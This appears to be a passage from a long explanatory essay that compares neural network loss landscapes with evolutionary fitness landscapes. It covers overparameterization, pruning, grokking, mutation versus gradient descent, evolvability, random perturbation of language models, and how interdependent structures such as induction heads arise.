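Suppose training has stopped at a bad minimum, and we replace one unit with weight vector **w** by two units with weight vectors α**w** and (1 − α)**w**, where α is between 0 and 1. A rectified linear unit's output scales with its weights, so the two units together give the same output as the original for every input. The loss stays the same, but their weight vectors can now turn in opposite directions.

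For example, a unit with weights (1, 0) can become two units with weights (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1). For the input (1, 1), the new units give 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to the original output of 1. For (−1, 1), the original and both new units give 0. But for (0, 1), the original gives 0 and the new pair gives 0.1. Separating the two units' weights in this way therefore raises the output only for inputs close to the boundary where the original unit switches on. If the network's output is too low for these inputs on average, the loss falls, and the former minimum is now a saddle.

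Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that such a unit exists at every bad minimum of a student no larger than its teacher, if the lengths of the student's weight vectors sum to at most *k*. They could not prove that this condition always holds, but it held at every minimum they found in students with 6 to 100 units. At each of these minima, splitting any unit produced a saddle.

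The theorem covers minima that the smaller network already had, but the larger network may have new ones. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, followed families of bad minima in the same task. One family disappears when the student has one extra unit, and another disappears when it has two. The second family exists for teachers with at least 6 units when the student is the same size, and at least 8 when the student has one extra unit. These are the smallest teacher sizes at which Safran and Shamir found bad minima in each case.

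### From isolated solutions to a connected set

Extra units can also connect separate minima. A network with just enough units to reach zero loss, *r* of them, typically has *r*! isolated solutions that differ only in the order of the units. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove that adding one unit to each hidden layer connects all of these solutions along paths of zero loss.

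The path resembles a sliding-tile puzzle in which the extra unit is the empty square. The extra unit's outgoing weight starts at zero, so its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output until they match those of another unit. That unit's outgoing weight then moves gradually to the copy, which leaves the original unit spare. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order.

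Şimşek and colleagues also count the flat pieces that make up this connected set. The number of ways to assign *m* units to *r* roles so that every role has at least one unit is

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m

where *i* runs from 1 to *r* and C(*r*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *r*. Three units can fill two roles in 2³ − 2 = 6 ways. In another 6 ways, two units fill the roles and the third is idle, so the set of solutions has 12 flat pieces. With four units and three roles, it has 60.

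The same formula counts saddles. If a network is too small for the task, each of its critical points reappears in a network of *m* units as G(*r*, *m*) flat sets of critical points, where *r* is now the smaller network's size. If the task needs 30 units and the network has 31, each critical point of a 29-unit network gives about 7 times as many flat sets as there are zero-loss pieces, and each critical point of a 28-unit network gives about 30 times as many. If the network has 300 units instead, zero-loss pieces outnumber these flat sets by more than 25,000 to one, provided that small networks do not have too many distinct critical points.

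These counts are only a rough guide to training, because a few large pieces could matter more than many small ones. But in experiments with a four-unit teacher, students with 5 units reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 units reached it from all 50. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) consider the size of the pieces as well as their number in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*. They prove that once a network is wide enough, widening it further makes a random start more likely to lie close to a solution.

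The extra units are often unnecessary after training. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 students with 10 units each on data from a four-unit teacher, and all 50 reached zero loss. Every student unit was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group that contributed nothing to the output, so each student could be cut down to four units without changing what it computed.

### Duplicated neurons and duplicated genes

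Spare capacity is also biologists' explanation for how genes gain new functions, an idea that the geneticist Susumu Ohno popularised in 1970. When a copying error duplicates a gene, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other acquires mutations that would have been harmful if there were only one copy.

Splitting a neuron is only partly like duplicating a gene. The split leaves the network's output unchanged because the two parts share the original neuron's contribution, whereas duplicating a gene often increases the amount of its product, which can itself be harmful or useful. The two parts of a split neuron also have to move in opposite directions at the same time. Gradient descent can do this because it updates every weight at once, but a mutation usually changes only one copy of a gene.

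Spare genes and spare neurons also tend to fail for opposite reasons. Most mutations that affect a gene's function damage it, so a spare gene usually stops working before it gains a new function. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights stay identical because they receive the same gradient from every mini-batch. Their weights must differ at least slightly at the start, and ordinary training ensures this by initializing every unit randomly. A population, by contrast, has a spare gene only after a duplication occurs and persists.

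### Letting removed weights return

Nobody knows the smallest network that could do a realistic task, but researchers can shrink a large one by pruning it, which usually means gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) removed 80 percent of the weights from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they restarted training with only the surviving connections, the network reached a clearly worse solution, even though the pruned network's better solution used the same connections. Reusing the original starting weights did not help.

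The researchers then looked for a downhill path from a poor solution to the good one. Along the straight line, the loss rose as high as in an untrained network. Garipov and colleagues' method found a curved path with a much lower barrier, but the loss still did not fall steadily, and a more flexible curve did no better. When the removed weights could take non-zero values, the search consistently found paths on which the loss fell almost all the way. These weights are zero at both ends of the path, so they serve the same purpose as the temporary amino acids that allowed GB1 to bypass fitness valleys.

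This is the most direct test so far of whether extra dimensions provide a way round a barrier in a realistic network. It isn't conclusive because, as Evci and colleagues acknowledge, the search may have missed a path within the restricted space. The search also used the location of the good solution, which isn't available during training. Even within the restricted space, the loss fell steadily along the straight line from each random start to the good solution, so a downhill route was available from the beginning, but training followed a different one.

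A network may not need all its extra dimensions at the same time. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) kept the number of weights constant but changed the connections during training, choosing which to use based on weight sizes and occasional gradient calculations. Their method matched the accuracy of methods that start with a full network.

Later work suggests that much of the difficulty comes from weights with the wrong sign. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) reports that when a full network gradually becomes sparse, its weights acquire the right signs early in training. Starting with those signs is enough to train the sparse network well, while a random start gives worse results. This may be because a weight has to pass through zero to change sign, and the barrier in the earlier example with loss (1 − *ab*)²/2 is at zero.

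*AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) studies training that alternates between using all the weights and only some. The full phases allow removed weights with large gradients to return and correct their signs, and the sparse phases refine the weights in use. The paper proposes a version that uses less computation by bringing back only a fraction of the removed weights. A pattern of connections found from one random start may also not suit another. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) reorders the units of the pattern to fit the new start, and reports only a small barrier between the resulting solution and one trained from the original start.

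### How many directions training needs

Pruning fixes most weights at zero. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) restricted training differently in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*. They chose *d* random directions in parameter space and allowed the network to move only along combinations of them. Moving along any one of these directions changes all the weights slightly. They repeated the experiment for different values of *d* and recorded how often training reached a given loss.

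The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 once *d* passed a threshold. The image classifiers tested had between about 20,000 and 270,000 parameters, and the threshold was a small fraction of this number. Lowering the target loss raised the threshold, while starting with a few steps of ordinary training reduced it.

Larsen and colleagues explain the threshold geometrically. In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane almost always meet, but two random lines almost never do, because the two objects' dimensions have to add up to at least three. Similarly, a random set of *d* directions is likely to reach the low-loss region if *d* plus the region's effective dimension, as seen from the starting point, is at least the total number of parameters. If 1,000 directions were enough for a network with 25,000 parameters, the low-loss region would have an effective dimension of about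 24,000.

Two differences may explain the apparent conflict with the ResNet-50 results, where even a heavily pruned network had far more free weights than the number of directions these small networks needed. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The type of restriction probably matters too, because a random subspace lets every weight change a little, whereas a fixed pruning pattern removes most weights.

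### Traps in wide networks

One can still construct a bad minimum in a network of any width. Suppose every rectified linear unit in a hidden layer has a bias (constant term) so negative that no training example activates it. The network then gives the same output for every example, and no small change to the weights of these units has any effect. If that output is the best constant answer, the network is at a local minimum. Random starts practically never produce this. If each of 1,000 units independently has an even chance of being active on a given example, the chance that none is active is 1 in 2^1000.

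*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) cites theorems showing that extremely wide networks have no suboptimal minima under general conditions, though those conditions must exclude cases like this one. The paper itself describes a less obvious kind of trap, where training often ends up.

Duplicating a unit at a critical point produces a line of critical points, because the two copies can share the original's outgoing weight in any proportion. Most such lines consist of saddles, but some include a stretch of minima. In small networks without biases, 10 to 30 percent of random starts ended on one of these stretches. Adding biases removed nearly all of them.

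But Martinelli and colleagues also found channels that run alongside these lines, and these remain when the network has biases. In a channel, the incoming weights of two units grow more and more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. The pair comes to compute a slope:

(σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε)) / 2ε → σ′(z)

where σ is the function each unit applies to its input *z*, and ε measures how far apart the two units are. If ε is 0.01, the outgoing weights are 50 and −50. If ε is 0.001, they are 500 and −500, but the result is almost the same. The loss therefore keeps falling extremely slowly as the weights grow, and the network never reaches the minimum, which lies at infinity.

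Training from standard random starts had a substantial chance of entering such a channel on every dataset tested, and the chance was higher when the function to be learned was more irregular. A network in a channel seems to be at a flat minimum unless it is inspected closely. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so the channels may do little harm. These experiments used small networks, and a penalty on large weights should close off the channels.

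### Waiting for noise to cross a barrier

A penalty on large weights can also create barriers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by three equal weights *w*, the ideal product is 0.8, and the loss includes a penalty on the squares of the weights:

L = (0.8 − w³)² / 2 + 0.3w²

With *w* at zero, the loss is 0.320. It rises to 0.326 when *w* is about 0.26, then falls to 0.233 when *w* is about 0.82. Small weights increase the penalty more than they reduce the error, because three weights of 0.1 have a product of only 0.001. Without the penalty, the starting point would be a saddle, but with it, training has to cross a barrier to reach the lower loss. With only two weights in the product, the penalty and the reduction in error would both grow as *w*² at first, and there would be no barrier.

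Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that barriers of this kind cause grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network's training loss has levelled off. Researchers first reported grokking in transformers learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock).

Ersoy and Wiesner trained three-layer linear networks with 170 parameters on data with two features to learn. From random starts, the networks learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. Networks started in a state that included only the stronger feature stayed there for about 5,500 passes before suddenly learning the weaker one. Networks that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 passes.

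If noise has to push the network over a barrier, the expected wait should be roughly

wait ≈ C × e^(barrier/noise)

where C is a constant and the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the mini-batch size. If the barrier is 5 times the noise, the exponential factor is about 150. Halving the noise raises it to about 22,000. Ersoy and Wiesner tested five learning rates over a tenfold range and found that the logarithm of the wait rose almost exactly in a straight line as the noise fell, as the formula predicts.

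The height of the barrier is much less certain. The slope of the line implies a height of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 calculated for the easiest route. The paper attributes the difference to the many other directions in parameter space. But in the paper's formula, those directions multiply the wait by a constant, which would not change the slope. An error in the estimated strength of the noise seems at least as likely an explanation.

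The evidence that this explains ordinary grokking is also weaker than the evidence for noise-driven escape. The networks were in the trap only because the researchers put them there, and in the main experiments performance on training data and new data improved together. A version with only 25 training examples did produce a gap between the two, which closed suddenly after about 1,500 passes through the training data. But these linear networks could not memorise their examples, which networks usually do before they grok. Ersoy and Wiesner also cite a competing study that found no entropic barrier and compared grokking to the slow settling of glass.

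The formula for how long training takes to cross a barrier is close to the one for sequential fixation, where the chance of crossing falls roughly as e^(−Nd). The barrier height corresponds to the mutation's fitness disadvantage *d*, and the mini-batch size divided by the learning rate corresponds to the population size *N*. But a very large population can also cross by stochastic tunnelling, which depends on rare mutants. A network in training has only one setting of its parameters at a time, so it can't cross this way, and reducing the noise only makes the wait longer.

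## Is the difference in the landscape or in the search method?

Networks may get stuck less often than populations because loss landscapes contain fewer traps, or because gradient descent uses better information about where to go. To separate the two explanations, researchers can change the landscape while keeping the search method fixed, or do the reverse. Safran and Shamir used gradient descent throughout and found that giving the student network one extra unit sharply reduced the share of runs that ended at a bad minimum, a difference due to the landscape. The reverse comparison keeps the landscape and replaces the gradient with trial and error.

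### How much one trial reveals

One backward pass gives the slope for every parameter, while testing a mutation shows only how much better or worse the mutant does. Measuring every slope by mutation would require changing each parameter separately, so a network with a billion parameters would need a billion trials for each step.

A search can make progress without measuring the slope for every parameter, because a small enough random change to all the parameters lowers the loss about half the time. But little of the movement is downhill. If each of *n* parameters changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the whole step is about σ√*n* long, while a successful step moves only about 0.8σ in the downhill direction. With 10,000 parameters, that is less than 1 percent of the step's length.

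The sideways movement does harm wherever the surface curves upward, so mutations have to be small. If the surface is a bowl that curves equally in all directions, a mutation of the best possible size makes, on average, about 0.4/*n* as much progress as one well-chosen gradient step. The gap is narrower if only a few hundred directions curve noticeably, because sideways movement in the others does almost no harm. How much the gradient's extra information helps therefore depends partly on the landscape.

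### Mutations that follow the gradient on average

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove that small random mutations with selection behave on average like gradient descent. Their procedure adds an independent random number to every parameter of a single network and keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where β sets how strict the selection is.

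A single parameter on an upward slope *g* is enough to show why this works. Changes of +ε and −ε are equally likely. The procedure always keeps −ε, which goes downhill, but keeps +ε only with a probability of about 1 − β*g*ε. The average move is therefore

½[ε(1 − βgε) − ε] = −½βgε²

Since the average of ε² is σ², this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. If the procedure rejects every harmful change, the average move still points straight down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

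Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 90 parameters that had to reproduce a sine curve. Its parameters, averaged over 1,000 runs, closely followed those of a network trained by gradient descent. The same was true of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaged over 100 runs.

The two methods followed the same path, but mutation took more steps. The 90-parameter networks reached the point of comparison after a million gradient steps or ten million trial mutations. The gradient steps were also far shorter than necessary, since steps ten times as long gave the same result. But as Whitelam and colleagues increased the size of the mutations, the two paths separated, and with very large mutations the network stopped learning.

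The proof assumes that mutations are so small that interactions between parameter changes are negligible. Genetic mutations cannot be made that small, so the equivalence does not cover the valleys that worried Wright.

Participants in an online debate about equivalences of this kind raised two further objections. The first is that the step sizes and the noise differ from those of SGD. Defenders replied that popular training methods already rescale the gradient, which is a reasonable answer about step sizes. The difference in noise may matter more, because noise affects which part of a low-loss region a network settles in. The mutations Whitelam and colleagues used are equally noisy in every direction, unlike mini-batch noise.

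The second objection is that a population spread out around a saddle would split into lineages going down different sides and soon resemble many separate training runs. Whether it splits depends on how much variation the population contains. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (2026) explains that if beneficial mutations are rare, the population moves as a single point, as in an adaptive walk. So the objection is strongest for large populations with high mutation rates, which are also the ones that cross valleys most easily.

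### Waiting near a saddle

Saddles also slow gradient descent and mutation for different reasons. Suppose the loss falls in one direction from a saddle and rises equally steeply in 99 others. A random change to all 100 parameters, starting exactly at the saddle, lowers the loss only if it moves farther in the one good direction than in the other 99 combined. The chance of this is about 1 in 10^16. Gradient descent also stalls exactly at the saddle, but after a slight displacement in the good direction it can follow the slope away. Mutations can use that slope only if they are much smaller than the displacement. If their size is fixed, a saddle can be almost as hard to leave as a local optimum.

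Genetic mutations usually change one site at a time, which improves the odds of a helpful change. If one of 100 possible mutations helps, about one mutation in 100 will be the helpful one, and a population mainly has to wait for it. *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this waiting in a model of a large population with rare mutations. In the model, a population is at a saddle when all its members are of one type and at least one fitter type is a single mutation away.

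If *k* beneficial mutations are available and each arises at rate λ per individual, a population of *N* waits about 1/(*k*λ*N*) generations for the first. A successful mutant then takes over in a time proportional to ln *N*. For example, with 100,000 individuals, ten beneficial mutations and a rate of one in a billion for each, the wait is about 1,000 generations. A mutant with a large advantage then takes over in roughly a dozen generations. A smaller advantage lengthens both times, since more mutants die out by chance and the survivors spread more slowly.

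Bakhtin and colleagues propose this as an explanation for punctuated equilibrium, the fossil record's pattern of long periods with little change and short bursts of rapid change. The pattern is pronounced only if harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones by a factor of at least about *N*, which they consider realistic for animals. An animal with ten million sites that encode amino acids has 190 million possible single changes. If about half are harmful, up to about 1,000 can be beneficial under this condition.

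Progress slows as a population nears a peak. If ten helpful mutations remain and can occur in any order, the waits add up to (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1)/(λ*N*), or about 29,000 generations with the numbers above, of which the last mutation takes 10,000. On a similar slope, a backward pass would identify all ten improvements at once, and a single step could begin making all of them. The population has an uphill route, but it is slow because it has no information about which mutations would help.

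Bakhtin and colleagues also argue that fitness landscapes contain many more saddles than peaks, so large populations can keep improving for a long time without crossing valleys. One of their reasons is that the best route between any two peaks must pass through a saddle. This shows that saddles are common, but an adaptive walk may still reach a peak before it meets many of them. On House of Cards landscapes, for example, walks end quickly even though most genotypes have a fitter neighbour. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves expect a population to end up on a local peak rather than the highest one.

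### What neither search can learn from averages

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which biological mechanisms could evolve in a realistic time if selection responds only to overall performance. In Valiant (2009), *Evolvability*, a mechanism is a function of *n* yes-or-no conditions, such as whether particular proteins are present in a cell. There is an ideal function *f*, which gives the best response to every combination of conditions. With yes and no written as 1 and −1, the performance of an organism's actual function *r* is

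Perf(r) = average of f(x) × r(x)

where the average runs over the conditions *x* that the organism meets. It is 1 if the two functions always agree, −1 if they never do, and 0 if they agree half the time. In each generation, a limited number of mutants are tested on a limited number of experiences. A class of functions is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

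Suppose the best response is to make a certain protein only when conditions 1 and 4 both hold. Mutations can add a condition to the organism's current rule, remove one, or swap one for another. There are about *n*² such mutations, so a population of moderate size can try them all. Valiant proves that rules of this kind are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common.

Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function's output depends on whether an odd number of conditions in some unknown subset hold, so changing any one of those conditions reverses the output. A parity rule that uses the wrong subset agrees with the correct rule exactly half the time, even if the two subsets differ by only one condition. Among parity rules, the landscape is therefore flat except at the correct rule.

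Trying other kinds of rule hardly helps. The squares of any function's correlations with the 2^*n* parity functions add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 of them. With 100 conditions, there are about 10^30 possible subsets. A search that cannot detect correlations below 0.01 would therefore need around 10^26 trials to be sure of finding the right subset.

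Feldman's *Robustness of Evolvability* builds on his earlier proof that the functions that can evolve are exactly those that can be learned, within reasonable limits, from correlation queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function and receives only an estimate of its correlation with the ideal function. Feldman shows that this result holds under many changes to the rules of mutation and selection, but changing the measure of performance can matter. For example, more functions are evolvable if fitness depends on squared error, although parity functions still are not.

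The gradient gives more information than a trial mutation, but information of the same type. With squared error, the part of each slope that depends on the correct outputs is the average of

correct output × rate of change of the network's output with that parameter

Each component of the gradient is a correlation between the ideal function and another function, so a backward pass through a billion-parameter network computes a billion of these correlations at once. For the parity problem with 100 conditions, that could reduce 10^26 trials to about 10^17 training steps, which is still far too many. Both searches fail here because of the landscape, even though gradient descent gets much more information from each step.

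This limit applies to averages known with limited precision. SGD with very small mini-batches responds to individual examples, so the limit does not strictly cover it. Methods that treat each example as an equation can learn parity easily and need only a few more than 100 examples to find the subset, so the data contain enough information, but averaging obscures it. Valiant's result also concerns a single fixed goal. He suggests that evolution reaches complex mechanisms through a series of goals, each evolvable given what came before.

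### Random changes to language models

Evolutionary search can improve large language models, which is surprising given how little a trial mutation reveals in a network with billions of parameters. Methods called evolution strategies make many randomly altered copies of a network, score each one, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which an evolution strategy rivalled the best reinforcement learning for improving pretrained language models, which have already been trained on large amounts of text.

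Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, removes even the gradual movement. It makes several thousand random changes to the pretrained weights, scores each altered model on a small set of examples, and keeps the best, usually 50. There is only one round, so no change builds on another. The selected models then answer new questions by majority vote.

The results depended strongly on size and pretraining. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, RandOpt did not improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters and only slightly improved a model with 0.5 billion. From about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose rapidly. Without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance rose steadily with size. Gan and Isola describe the large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of good solutions.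 Most of these solutions are specialists, and the changes that help most on one task tend to hurt performance on others.

With the same training computation, RandOpt matched or beat standard methods in most tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the vote gives it an advantage. On Countdown, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70 percent using RandOpt with 2,000 guesses, while reinforcement learning and evolution strategies reached about 79 percent when they could also vote over 50 answers.

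Some of the improvement is also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7 percent with RandOpt. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. The second figure is large enough to show that random changes can do more than correct the format of answers.

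Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation for why good changes are so common. They found that most of the effect of LoRA, a standard way to adapt a pretrained model by training a small update to each weight matrix, came from a shift in the model's internal activity that was the same for every input. Training only a constant shift for each layer raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for LoRA. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift required training about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA required 9.2 million.

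Gröger and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already has the abilities the task requires and only needs a push to use them. If many different pushes would work, the region of better settings around the model would be wide, and random guesses could hit it. The constant shift is not the only way to improve the model, since removing the shared part from LoRA's update left 61 percent of the gain. The shared part was also less effective when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher, that pretraining could not have taught it.

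These experiments show that the region around a large pretrained model is easy to search, even with very little information, but not that the whole landscape is. Gradient descent had already brought the models to that region, and Gan and Isola caution that finding such a starting point may still require a structured search. Random guessing fails without pretraining, but this does not show that valleys block the way. A single small jump fails whenever good solutions are too far away, even if a downhill path leads to them.

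## How structures with interdependent parts arise in organisms and in networks

Some structures stop working if any one of their parts is missing. A search by small improvements seems unlikely to build them, because no part would be useful until all of them were in place. On a fitness landscape, such a structure would be a peak surrounded by a wide plateau or valley that a population would have little chance of crossing.

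The basic explanation of how interdependent parts evolve is still the one the American geneticist Hermann Muller gave in a 1918 paper on lethal genes, quoted on the evolution website TalkOrigins. Muller described a machine built up gradually, with parts that were at first "merely an asset" but "finally became necessary" because other parts had changed in ways that depended on them. He therefore expected most mutations to be lethal or at least harmful. He made the point again in 1939, according to *The Mullerian Two-Step, or Why Behe's "Irreducible Complexity" is silly*. Muller had predicted such structures as the ordinary result of gradual evolution. The biochemist Michael Behe later called them "irreducibly complex" and argued that gradual evolution could not produce them.

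Suppose an organism with fitness 1.00 gains part P, which raises its fitness to 1.05. A mutation Q then adapts the rest of the machine to P. With P present, Q raises fitness to 1.10, but without P it would lower fitness to 0.60, which makes this a case of simple sign epistasis. Fitness has risen at every step, yet losing P would now reduce it from 1.10 to 0.60. Deleting P produces a genotype that the population never passed through, so a knockout experiment can show that the structure needs P now, but not whether its ancestors did.

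A part can also help build a structure and then disappear. A stone arch falls if any stone is missing, but masons can lay the stones one at a time on a wooden frame and then remove the frame. The temporary mutation *C* in the earlier three-site landscape plays the same role as the frame.

### Evolving a logic function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues followed the evolution of a complex function from start to finish in a computer. Each population consisted of 3,600 programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for the energy to run their instructions. The ancestor had 50 instructions, drawn from 26 possible kinds, and could only copy itself.

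Programs received extra energy for performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The simplest functions doubled a program's energy supply, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions, *nand*, performs any logic, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU, along with instructions that move the data. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

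| Environment | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for all nine functions | 50 | 23 |
| No reward for one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| Reward for EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested about 21.5 million genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned energy. They still failed, because selection had nothing to preserve until the whole function worked. But no particular simpler function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 successful lines just before EQU appeared.

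Lenski and colleagues examined one of these lines in detail. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and it lost the function if any one of 35 particular instructions was replaced with a blank. By Behe's criterion it was irreducibly complex, yet it differed by a single mutation from its parent, which could not perform EQU. The parent already had almost all the instructions needed for EQU, because 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions.

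Evolution often builds new structures by changing the function of old ones in this way. Lenski and colleagues cite a 1997 study that traced an antifreeze protein in Antarctic fish to the gene for a digestive enzyme. In their own experiment, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function in 20 of the 23 populations. It would also have been harmful in 20 of the 23 if EQU had earned no reward.

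In the line the researchers examined, 45 of the 111 steps up to and including EQU raised fitness when they occurred, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but the one immediately before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype. One of their offspring gained the mutation that produced EQU, and its descendants took over the population. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been necessary. Five of the 23 populations had a harmful mutation one step before EQU, and three of these mutations were necessary for it.

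These three populations crossed a valley by stochastic tunnelling, helped by a very high mutation rate. A particular change at a particular site occurred about once in 10,000 copies, roughly a million times the rate in *E. coli*, so a population of 3,600 would produce it about every three generations. The experiment shows that harmful steps can matter, but with such a high mutation rate it can't show how often they matter in nature.

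Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediates. I think that is a fair reply to Behe, but a simulation can't settle whether a given natural structure had useful intermediates.

### Dependence without any advantage

Parts can also come to depend on one another without improving anything. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution. One well-studied example is a ring of proteins in the vacuolar ATPase, a molecular pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic. Most organisms with cell nuclei build the ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi need three.

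In 2012 Gregory Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed ancestral versions of these proteins and tested them in living yeast. A single ancestral protein could replace both Vma3 and Vma11, two modern proteins that descend from it through a gene duplication. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* describes how both became indispensable. The ancestral protein had all the surfaces needed to fit beside any of its neighbours. After the duplication, one copy could lose one of these surfaces without harm, because the other copy could still fill the positions that required it. The other copy then lost a different surface, and from then on the ring needed both. One mutation in each protein is enough to reproduce these losses.

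*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* notes that the change gave the pump no new function, so it could plausibly have been neutral. A process like this tends to run in one direction because more mutations can spoil a surface than restore it. If 20 mutations would spoil it and only one would restore it, drift would spoil it 20 times as often as it restored it. The process never has to cross a fitness valley, but once both surfaces are gone, losing either gene is harmful.

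At least eight duplications similar to the one in fungi have occurred in other branches of life. This is consistent with the neutral route being easy, but also with the more complex ring having a small advantage that the yeast experiments missed. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, probably evolved through both neutral and useful steps. Its ancestors may have joined into pairs without any benefit, but when the pairs joined into groups of four, the protein immediately bound and released oxygen more effectively.

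Georg Hochberg and colleagues proposed a more general mechanism in 2020, called a hydrophobic ratchet. Hydrophobic amino acids repel water, and a protein with many of them on its surface tends to clump or misfold. If two copies of a protein stick together, the surfaces between them are shielded from water, so hydrophobic mutations there do little harm and build up over time. The copies then can't separate without exposing a hydrophobic patch that would damage them, even if pairing never improved the protein's function.

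*An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* examines complexes made of identical proteins and concludes that assembly probably contributes nothing to biochemical function in a significant fraction of them. It also finds signs of selection at the surfaces where the copies meet. Amino acids there evolve together more than they do with the rest of the protein, and cysteine, which could form unwanted bonds, is much rarer than expected from mutation alone. So even if a complex formed for no functional reason, selection can maintain it once the proteins depend on it.

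### A circuit of two attention heads

The best-studied interdependent structure in a neural network is the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in a text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes the network more likely to predict "Dursley".

Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head copies information to each token's position from earlier positions. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, and copies most from the positions where the two match best. An induction head needs an attention head in an earlier layer to prepare the keys:

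1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a position that carries this record, finds "Dursley", and copies it to the output.

The induction head needs the previous-token head's record of preceding tokens to find a match, and that record has no use without the induction head. The pair therefore looks like two mutations that help only together.

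Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. This advantage was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the training loss, which had been levelling off, briefly fell faster. One-layer models never formed induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

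The average loss fell as the new circuit formed, but some predictions got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the model became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the architecture so that each key could mix information from the current and previous tokens, which supplied the first half of the circuit from the start. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This is strong evidence that the lack of that half had been causing the delay, at least in small models.

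The evidence that induction heads explain most in-context learning is weaker for large models than for small ones. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, based on about 15 snapshots of each training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the behaviour depends on it at that stage of training. Gene knockouts have the same limitation.

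### Which parts have to come first

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires an induction head. The network was given two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label another copy of one of them. The labels changed randomly from one example to the next, so memorising them didn't help. With five possible labels, random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in the example, and its accuracy stayed at 50 percent for a long time before jumping to 99.99 percent.

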